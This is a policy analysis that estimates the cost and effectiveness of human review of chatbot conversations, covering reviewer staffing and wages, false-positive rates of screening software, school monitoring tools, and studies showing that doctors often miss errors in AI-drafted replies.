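OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By the end of November, it was running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Consumers bring in roughly half of the revenue, and OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

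OpenAI's consumer business earns about $25 billion a year, or 1.6 cents per message. Reading one exchange for 30 seconds costs 2.4 cents at the Kenyan wage and 17 cents at the American one. Kenyan reviewers would cost more than consumers pay, and American reviewers would cost more than five times OpenAI's total revenue.

At Ghanaian base pay, the middle case drops to about £6.6 billion a year, which OpenAI might be able to afford if it raised prices. But reporters and lawyers already treat those wages as a scandal, and OpenAI could not afford to have people read every conversation if the mandate also required decent pay.

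Social media companies already employ people to read what the public writes. TikTok has 3,738 moderators for 189 million monthly users in the European Union, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). At the same ratio, a company with 1.2 billion users would employ about 24,000 moderators, while the middle case requires 360 times as many.

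TikTok needs so few moderators because they don't look at everything. Social Media Today reports that automated systems, with no human review, made 94.1% of TikTok's removals for rule violations in the first half of 2026. Meta is also shifting to automated review. AI already did half of its content review by June 2026, and the company planned to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). A duty to read every chat would therefore require chatbot companies to hire more reviewers than social media companies ever had, while those companies are cutting theirs.

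### Reading only some of the traffic

A national law would presumably cover only that country's users. Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* reports that American users sent about 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily prompts in 2025, or 13%. If that share hasn't changed, reading every American exchange in the middle case would take 1.1 million people and cost $35 billion a year at $15 an hour.

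Reading only messages on certain subjects would save more. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. Reading that 2.3% worldwide would take about 197,000 people and cost between $0.9 billion and $6.2 billion a year. Covering only American users would take about 26,000 people and cost $0.8 billion a year at the American wage. OpenAI could afford that, though the team would still be huge.

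Those savings depend on which conversations are judged to need a reader. A different study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found that "expressive" conversations, in which people attach a personal disclosure to a practical request, had grown to a fifth or more of use. If a fifth of all messages worldwide needed a reader, the middle case would cost $8 billion at Kenyan pay and $54 billion at American pay.

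The 2.3% figure also leaves out some of the people lawmakers worry about most, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18. A filter for intimate topics could easily have missed Brooks, who was writing about weaknesses in the internet. Software would have to sort the conversations, and the actual saving would depend on its mistakes.

### What approval does to the wait

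The estimates so far assume that people can read conversations hours later. If a person has to approve each reply before the user sees it, the user has to wait while the reviewer reads. At 30 seconds per exchange, a conversation of 20 exchanges takes ten minutes longer, even if a reviewer is always free.

Reviewers won't always be free. Suppose that one reviewer handles a small language, that messages arrive at random, and that reading times vary widely around an average of 30 seconds. A standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait, including the reading, as

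average wait = average reading time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

Keeping waits short requires paying reviewers for idle time. Users wait an average of one minute for a reviewer who is busy half the time, and five minutes for one who is busy 90% of the time.

A large pool of reviewers mostly avoids this problem, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. But surges still cause delays. If, for one hour, messages arrive 10% faster than the pool can read them, the last user in that hour waits about six minutes. If they arrive twice as fast as the pool can read them, the wait is an hour. The company would have to hire enough reviewers for its busiest hours, whereas reviewers who read conversations afterwards can catch up overnight.

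Large pools also mean that the next free reviewer has probably not seen the earlier part of the conversation. If a new reviewer reads the whole conversation before approving each reply, the first reads one exchange, the second reads two, and so on. A conversation of 20 exchanges then takes 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 readings instead of 20, more than ten times the work.

The company could assign one reviewer to the whole conversation. That person would either wait while the user thinks and types, or handle several conversations at once and risk confusing them. Written summaries of earlier messages would help, but a reviewer who relies on a summary can't notice what it leaves out.

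For these reasons, having a person approve every reply would probably cost several times more than the figure in the table, and it would make the product feel more like email than chat.

### What random samples can find

Reading a random 1% of conversations costs 1% as much. In the middle case, that means 86,000 reviewers and $390 million to $2.7 billion a year, which OpenAI could pay.

Having people read a random 1% of conversations would protect very few people. If conversations average ten exchanges, there are 440 million a day. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers would see only 4,400 of the 440,000 dangerous conversations each day. Someone who had 30 dangerous conversations in a month would have a 26% chance that a reviewer read at least one.

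Samples are much better at measuring how common a problem is, and a company needs far less than 1% of its traffic to do that. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100,000 should contain about 100 dangerous ones. The actual number would usually fall between 80 and 120, so the company would learn the rate to within about 20%. At five minutes per conversation, the reviewers' wages would total roughly $24,000 in Kenya or $167,000 in the United States.

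The precision of the estimate depends on how many dangerous conversations are in the sample, and hardly at all on the size of the service, so a small companion app would need about as large a sample as ChatGPT. Very rare dangers are harder to measure. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of the same size has a 37% chance of containing none.

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise dangerous conversations. If they miss 40% of them, the measured rate will be 40% too low, however many conversations they read. A regulator could still learn a lot about whether a new model was making users worse off by having the same reviewers read a sample of conversations from before its introduction and another from after. This would cost less than one engineer's salary.

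### Turnover and languages

The company would also have to replace reviewers who leave. If half leave each year and each replacement needs four weeks of paid training, the training adds only about 4% to the wage bill, but in the middle case the company has to recruit 4.3 million people a year. For comparison, Kenya's Data Labelers Association met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). The company would have to sustain about seventy times that pace indefinitely.

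High turnover also affects quality. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes organisations where AI produces drafts faster than experts can check them, so some experts "let it go" and others burn out and leave. Their replacements are often more junior and more willing to approve whatever the AI has written. This evidence comes from an industry panel about office work, not chatbot moderation, but reviewers with 30 seconds per exchange seem likely to face similar or worse pressures.

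Reviewers would also have to cover many languages. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Reviewers for those languages are easy enough to find. Small languages are harder to staff, because keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time people (168 hours a week divided by 40). In 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, enough to keep about one on duty at a time, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Euronews, 2024).

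In the four countries of the donated-conversation study, people who disclosed something personal were less likely than others to be writing in the country's dominant language. A company that reviewed only each country's main language may therefore miss a disproportionate share of the important conversations, because they are in languages that are hard to find reviewers for.

Software may not be an adequate substitute for human readers. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's staff, its AI moderation handles nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and "skeleton teams" are left to deal with the results. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all of Meta's content could hide poor results in less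 widely used languages.

### Injury to the reviewers

Some reviewers will be hurt by what they read. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that doctors had diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya, who had viewed murders, suicides and child sexual abuse. Small surveys also suggest harm. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, who reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety and depression. Six in ten of the 57 Kenyan data workers in WageIndicator's survey called their work mentally exhausting, but they answered during mass layoffs, when many had other reasons to feel exhausted.

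Legal claims by moderators give a rough idea of the cost. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by about 11,250 American moderators, or about $4,600 each. If 8.6 million reviewers received the same average sum, the total would be about $40 billion, as much as a year of their wages at the Kenyan rate. Coda Story reported that more than 180 moderators in Kenya were suing Meta for $1.6 billion. That is nearly $9 million each, but no court had awarded it.

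Facebook's moderators are an imperfect comparison, because they looked at images and videos that other people had reported as horrific. A person reading every ChatGPT conversation would spend most of the day on homework, recipes and emails. They would be quite bored, but would rarely see disturbing material.

In the invented example from the first section, a flagged conversation is about 80 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. If people read only flagged conversations, the company needs far fewer reviewers, but each of them reads far more disturbing material. The tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with disturbing chats was in that position. This cheaper system is likely to injure fewer reviewers, but more severely, so its budget should include counselling, shorter shifts and time away from reviewing.

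### Why official estimates are so much smaller

The European Commission's estimates of the cost of human oversight are far lower than these. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the Commission estimated that the time spent overseeing a high-risk system would cost organisations €5,000 to €8,000 a year. In the supporting study, the human oversight cost was €7,764 for a system worth €170,000.

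The Commission was estimating what it costs one organisation to supervise one system, such as software that sorts job applications, not what it costs to read every chatbot conversation. At €30 an hour, €8,000 pays for about 267 hours of an employee's time. At 30 seconds per chatbot exchange, the employee could read 88 exchanges a day, averaged over a year, which is what 24 average ChatGPT users produce.

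The total cost of any oversight rule has two parts:

total cost = fixed cost per system × number of systems + cost per conversation reviewed × number of conversations reviewed

The fixed part of the cost covers writing procedures, training staff and building a dashboard with a stop button, and it is the same whether a system has a thousand users or a billion. The other part grows with use. If a rule lets a company decide how many conversations its staff look at, an official can reasonably treat this part as small. But if a rule requires a person to read every conversation, it is nearly the whole cost, because a single system, ChatGPT, has trillions of exchanges a year.

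California's privacy regulator faced a milder version of the same issue with its rules on automated decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. In 2024 it estimated that these rules, together with requirements for cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It later narrowed the rules, which lowered the estimate. In some cases, a business doesn't have to let people opt out of automated decisions if they can appeal to a human who has the authority to change the outcome. Human reviewers then handle only the decisions that people appeal, which are normally a small share of the total.

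The official analysis of SB 903, the vetoed California bill on AI in psychotherapy, gives no cost figure. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) describes as "unknown, potentially significant" the cost to the state boards that license health professionals, which would have had to write regulations and investigate complaints. The committee's job was to protect the state budget, so it did not estimate what therapists or app companies would spend on reviewing and approving the AI's recommendations. That cost would have depended on how many recommendations an app made and how long a clinician took to review each one. Five minutes of a therapist's time costs far more than 30 seconds of a moderator's, and there may not be enough therapists to do the work.

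## Can software pick out the conversations a person should see?

Software can find most messages that are openly dangerous, in under a second and for a small fraction of a cent each. It also flags so many harmless messages that they can easily make up nine tenths of what reviewers read. It does worse when danger builds up over a long conversation.

### From a score to a reviewer's queue

In flagged review, a classifier gives each message a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the message resembles dangerous examples. The company picks a threshold, and every message that scores above it goes to the next stage. At a threshold of 0.9, reviewers would see few harmless messages but would miss many people who express despair indirectly. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would show reviewers more of those people, but also a lot of song lyrics and crime fiction.

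A company can put a second, slower program between the classifier and the reviewer. A Microsoft team built such a system for *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. Its classifier looks for eight behaviours in the chatbot's replies, such as claiming to be conscious or promising to always agree with the user. The team set the threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of cases, and a language model then judged what the classifier passed on. On test data, the two stages together caught 76% of cases, and 86% of their flags were correct. On a collection of everyday chatbot conversations, the classifier cut the language model's workload by 97.1%.

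The remaining cases join a queue. If more arrive than the reviewers can read, the queue grows every day unless somebody drops the lower-scoring cases, which amounts to raising the threshold. Staffing therefore limits how many dangerous conversations a company catches, however good its software is. The tiny OpenAI team that the Pulitzer Center described as unable to keep up presumably faced this problem.

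### How common the danger signs are

The best figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that small changes in method can change them a lot. A company also needs a detector to find such messages, so the true rates are higher if the detector misses indirect language.

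The figures are more than a year old, but NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used them in September 2026 to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. If the rates still hold and ChatGPT receives 4.4 billion messages a day (the middle estimate in the previous section), about 2.2 million messages a day show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

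Danger signs are more common in products that people use for emotional support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.05% of messages, because a conversation contains many messages, but the difference is probably real.

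### Why most alarms are false

Take a million ChatGPT messages, of which 500 are dangerous, matching OpenAI's 0.05%. The measures from the first section are related as follows:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags 475 of the 500 dangerous messages and 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless ones. About 4.5% of the flagged messages are dangerous, so reviewers read 21 harmless messages for every dangerous one. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the detector flags about 1,000 harmless messages, and 32% of the flagged messages are dangerous. For at least half the flags to be correct, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,100 harmless messages.

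Better sensitivity hardly changes the positive predictive value. If a detector caught all 500 dangerous messages but still had a 1% false positive rate, 4.8% of the messages it flagged would be dangerous.

### What flagged review would cost

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, enough to read some of the surrounding conversation. The table applies the example to 4.4 billion messages a day, using the previous section's wages and working hours.

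| False positive rate | Flags per day | Correct flags | Reviewers | Yearly wages at $2.20 an hour | Yearly wages at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 million | 4.5% | 896,000 | $4.1 billion | $28 billion |
| 0.1% | 6.5 million | 32% | 126,000 | $580 million | $3.9 billion |
| 0.01% | 2.5 million | 83% | 49,000 | $230 million | $1.5 billion |

If the software had a 1% false positive rate, paying people American wages to review the flagged conversations would cost more than OpenAI's consumer business earns. OpenAI could probably afford the review if the rate were 0.1%, but it would need more than 30 times as many reviewers as TikTok has moderators in the European Union.

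Even with no false alarms, software would flag 2.1 million messages a day, which would take about 41,000 reviewers to check. Reviewing people instead of messages could reduce the work, since someone in crisis may send dozens of messages in an evening. If 0.15% of 1.2 billion users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, that is 1.8 million people. Looking at each of them once a week for five minutes would take 5,000 reviewers and cost $23 million to $156 million a year.

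But when messages are grouped by person, each message adds to the chance that the person is wrongly flagged. The average user sends about 26 messages a week. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of messages at random, it wrongly flags about 2.5% of users each week, or 30 million people. Reviewing them would take more than 80,000 staff. In practice, the software would probably make repeated errors about the same people, such as novelists and medical students, so fewer people would be flagged.

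A company that wants a smaller team has to limit the team to the most urgent cases. A thousand reviewers could read about 51,000 flags a day, equal to roughly 2% of the number of messages with suicidal signs.

### How well current software performs

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 screening systems from 17 developers. Some were small models built for screening, and others were general language models instructed to do the same job. The table gives results for some of the best at recognising harmful requests and replies.

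| System | What it checks | Harmful items caught | False positive rate | Delay | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | User's message | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | User's message | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | User's message | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
| Qwen3Guard | Chatbot's reply | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | Chatbot's reply | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
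| Ministral 3B | Chatbot's reply | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |

The software is cheap compared with human reviewers. At the price in the table, running Qwen3Guard on 4.4 billion user messages a day would cost about $207 million a year. Processing many messages at once lowers the price to $0.004 per thousand messages, or about $6 million a year. The software is also fast enough to check a message before the chatbot answers it.

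The test that found a false positive rate of 0.0% included only 300 harmless items, too few to show that the base rate problem is solved. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 tries with no errors. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a company would need 126,000 reviewers or 896,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

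The items were also easier to classify than real traffic, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, where one would expect most false alarms. Self-harm was only one of their 11 categories of harm, which also included cyberattacks and hate speech. A system that recognises harmful requests well can still be bad at recognising a person in danger, who may not be requesting anything.

The Ash study used real conversations, though most of its authors work for the company that makes Ash. In the random sample of 600, a language model acting as judge flagged 11 conversations, including all six that clinicians considered genuine, so 54.5% of its flags were correct. Its false positive rate was 0.84%, slightly below the 1% in the example above, but its flags were correct much more often because genuine cases were 20 times as common. If it had the same error rates on messages with ChatGPT's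 base rate, only 5.6% of its flags would be correct. Because the sample contained only six genuine cases, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because nobody sees them. To find some, Stamatis and colleagues ran the judge over 20,000 conversations. They gave clinicians the ones that the judge had flagged but Ash's live safety classifier had not, and the clinicians confirmed 80 missed cases. The classifier had caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier caught at most 85% of the genuine cases that the judge flagged.

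One user had a private code for self-harm, and the classifier missed later messages written only in that code. A human reviewer who hadn't read the earlier explanation of the code would probably have missed them too.

Other companies' systems also miss cases. A report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) found such failures in OpenAI's product.

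### False alarms in schools

American schools have used flagged review for years. Thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to screen what students write on school accounts, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). The companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, but the Associated Press obtained records kept by the school district in Lawrence, Kansas.

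Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 were false alarms from homework. One student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Students in a photography class had to go to the principal's office because the software had wrongly detected nudity in their pictures.

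A positive predictive value of just over a third is much better than 4.5%. However, Gaggle uses people as well as AI to review students' material, according to the student newspaper LHS Budget (2024). If those reviewers checked the alerts before sending them, about two-thirds of the alerts they sent were still false alarms. The district renewed the contract for $53,000 in 2024. At that price, it paid roughly $110 for each alert that mattered, not counting the time its staff spent on the false alarms.

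District officials later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. This may also have made the software miss more students in danger, but the records contain only alerts, so they can't show whether it did. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The digital rights group EFF reports that Gaggle, using measures it designed itself, claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. Testing that claim would require knowing what would have happened to those students without an alert.

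The number of alerts varies widely between districts. Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students, and its school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Lawrence, a much smaller district, received more than ten times as many per year. The two districts may have used different settings, or Polk County may have counted only the alerts that reached its safety officers.

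O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found little research on whether monitoring students online works. They examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six said they had a human review team. Teachers and counsellors presumably have to sort the other companies' alerts themselves, so the price of the software leaves out much of the cost of review.

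The Lawrence school district replaced Gaggle with another monitoring program in 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025).

### Danger that builds slowly

Screening software works much better on short texts than on long ones. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 screening models on harmful passages placed inside harmless text from Wikipedia. As the combined text grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful passages the models caught fell from 76% to 25%. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was about 30 times longer than the longest of these texts.

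Splitting a long text into pieces and screening each one recovers some of the loss, but it doesn't help much when the danger only shows in the pattern across pieces. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which studied real conversations, argues that safeguards should detect a false belief as it grows across many messages. Some of the conversations appeared to begin as role-play or fiction and only gradually turned into delusion, so a detector that judged each message separately would have been right not to flag any of the first hundred.

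*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* found that, across 810 simulated conversations, the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Some conversations hardly worsened, some worsened gradually, some worsened sharply early on and stayed bad, and others worsened and then recovered. Software that judges one message at a time should catch a sharp early change quickly, but it would tend to catch gradual worsening late and might send a reviewer to a conversation that had already recovered.

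Software can instead read each message together with everything before it. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, the health company Sword Health tested this on simulated conversations. The software caught 92% of the conversations in which psychologists saw a risk, but also flagged 15% of the safe ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 0.6% of its flags would be correct. The share would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, because even the safe conversations in the test came from accounts of mental health problems.

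The software was also often late. Its first flag came at the same point as the psychologists' in 55% of risky conversations, one turn later in 14%, and two or more turns later in 21%. A two-turn delay makes little difference to a reviewer who opens the case an hour later, but it matters if the software is supposed to stop the chatbot's next reply.

Adding up the flags in a conversation, an approach described in the first section, can also cut false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of replies in harmless conversations, and an alarm requires ten flagged replies out of 100. If the errors are independent, fewer than one in a million harmless conversations will trigger the alarm, while a conversation in which each reply has a 20% chance of being flagged will almost always trigger it. But the errors may not be independent, since someone who spends the evening writing a bleak novel with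 a chatbot could trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

OpenAI has also tried to address this with safety summaries, which carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. It reports that its updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were in separate conversations. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still responds badly. They also measure only ChatGPT's replies, not how many cases reach a reviewer.

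There is little evidence about conversations that last for weeks, partly because experts have to read the test material. Only 47 of the 400 conversations in Sword Health's detection test had 19 or more turns. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) limited its conversations to 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the clinicians' workload even.

### When experts disagree about the answer

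A detector's measured accuracy depends on the experts who label the test cases, and experts often disagree. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

Suppose every reply has a correct label, each clinician is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 71% to 77% of the time, *p* is between about 82% and 87%. Software that was always right would therefore match a single clinician's labels only about 82% to 87% of the time, and would fail a test that required a 95% match.

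Some replies may not have one correct label. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using the same instructions. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed systematically because each had a coherent but different view of good care. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse.

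Experts seem to agree more about whether someone is in danger than about how a chatbot should answer, which is good for flagged review. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among Sword Health's psychologists was 0.79 on whether a conversation contained risk and what kind, but 0.43 on whether the chatbot had escalated properly. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction, with agreement between two raters of 0.79 on the category of a case and 0.59 on crisis resources.

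Even for danger, the way a company combines its experts' opinions can change the software's measured accuracy. Sword Health's main analysis counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist thought so. By that standard, 84% of the software's flags for harm to others were correct. When the researchers used a majority vote instead, the figure for the same software and conversations fell to 55%.

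A law that requires software to catch 95% of dangerous conversations would need to specify who labels the test cases and how to settle disagreements. Otherwise a company could choose the procedure that gives it the best score.

### When software can act alone

Whether software needs a person to confirm a flag depends on how much harm a mistaken action does. Acting on a flag is worthwhile when

probability of danger > harm of a needless action ÷ (harm of a needless action + benefit of a justified one)

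Suppose the benefit of showing a hotline number to someone in crisis is 100 times the harm of showing it to someone who doesn't need it. The software should then show the number whenever the chance that someone is in crisis is above about 1%, so even the detector with a 4.5% positive predictive value is accurate enough. With a 1% false positive rate, the average ChatGPT user would see a needless hotline number about once a month. This is a small annoyance, though some people might learn to ignore the message.

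Sending the police, by contrast, makes sense only if the probability of danger is above 50%, assuming a needless visit does as much harm as a justified one does good. Neither the 4.5% detector nor the 32% one meets that standard, so somebody or something has to check the flag before the police are sent.

Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the dangerous cases in the queue and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones. If 32% of the original flags were correct, 81% of the confirmed ones are. If only 4.5% were correct, review raises that to just 30%, so even a good reviewer can't make up for a poor detector. Review also rejects some dangerous cases, which reduces the share of all dangerous cases caught from 95% to 85.5%.

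A second program could do some of this checking for much less money, as it does in the Microsoft and Sword Health systems. For simple responses, the chatbot itself may be enough. In 77 of the 80 cases that Ash's safety classifier missed, the chatbot gave the user crisis resources without human involvement.

Human review helps most when a case depends on something the software handles badly, such as a joke between friends or a change in the user's behaviour over several weeks. It helps less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the software, for instance because they see only the flagged message and its high risk score.

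## Do trained reviewers notice harmful answers?

Trained reviewers often miss harmful answers. In the experiment that most resembles approving a chatbot's replies, doctors missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. Results in other studies vary widely, and training, warnings and experience help less than one might hope.

### Doctors editing AI drafts

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. The doctor edits and sends the reply, so there is a human in the loop.

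Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of check in a study for the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI drafts to review in a simulation. Four of the drafts had significant errors:

- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
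- a generic answer about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can be fatal

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The average doctor missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and at least 13 doctors missed each error. Five noticed the error involving ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

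Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited a flawed draft and left the error in. A regulator therefore can't treat edits as proof that somebody checked the substance.

After the test, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, a more accurate chatbot would be harder to supervise, because its reviewers would see fewer errors.

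The study was small and had no comparison group of doctors answering without drafts, some of whom might also have overlooked the blood clot. Still, a sensitivity of 33% is well below the 60% in the first section's invented example. If that example used 33% and the other two steps stayed the same, supervision would prevent about 80 of 1,000 harms instead of 144.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, compared GPT-4's answers to 100 hypothetical patient queries with those of six radiation oncologists, as TechTarget describes. They judged that a small minority of GPT-4's drafts could have caused severe harm if a doctor had sent them unedited. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, called a human in the loop "an essential safety step" but not a complete solution.

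Careful checking also takes time. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). A doctor who uses the drafts to save time therefore has a reason to skim them.

Much less is known about checking in ordinary practice. Doctors now also use AI to write notes of their consultations, on the assumption that they will catch its mistakes. *From authoring to editing* points out that this requires doctors to be competent at reviewing the notes and to actually review them, and that the published evidence covers neither.

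### What wrong advice does to a judgement

Automation bias is easiest to measure when an AI gives an opinion and an expert makes the final decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

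| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were simulated, though, so we can't tell from these figures how radiologists would treat a real product whose track record they knew.

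Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

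Doctors offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 points across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group chose to consult the AI.

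The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap is the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that compared bad advice with no advice. Wrong recommendations made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were alone, so the bad advice did mislead them.

However, most AI advice is correct, and correct advice helps. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

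In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 64.6%. When they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may have come from harder questions. Still, it seems likely that an AI's errors are most dangerous when they appear to be supported by evidence.

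Some studies find much less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 assessments in which medical experts used AI to judge whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of them (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice from the AI. Experts who were initially right yielded to wrong advice more than 7% of the time, because the 560 also include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The AI's advice also led experts to correct 29 mistakes, slightly fewer than it caused.

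The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model developed at Google. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They identified most of the hallucinations and often described them as mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. Cardiologists working with AMIE also made fewer errors overall. These cardiologists were working in their own specialty and could check AMIE's responses against the test results.

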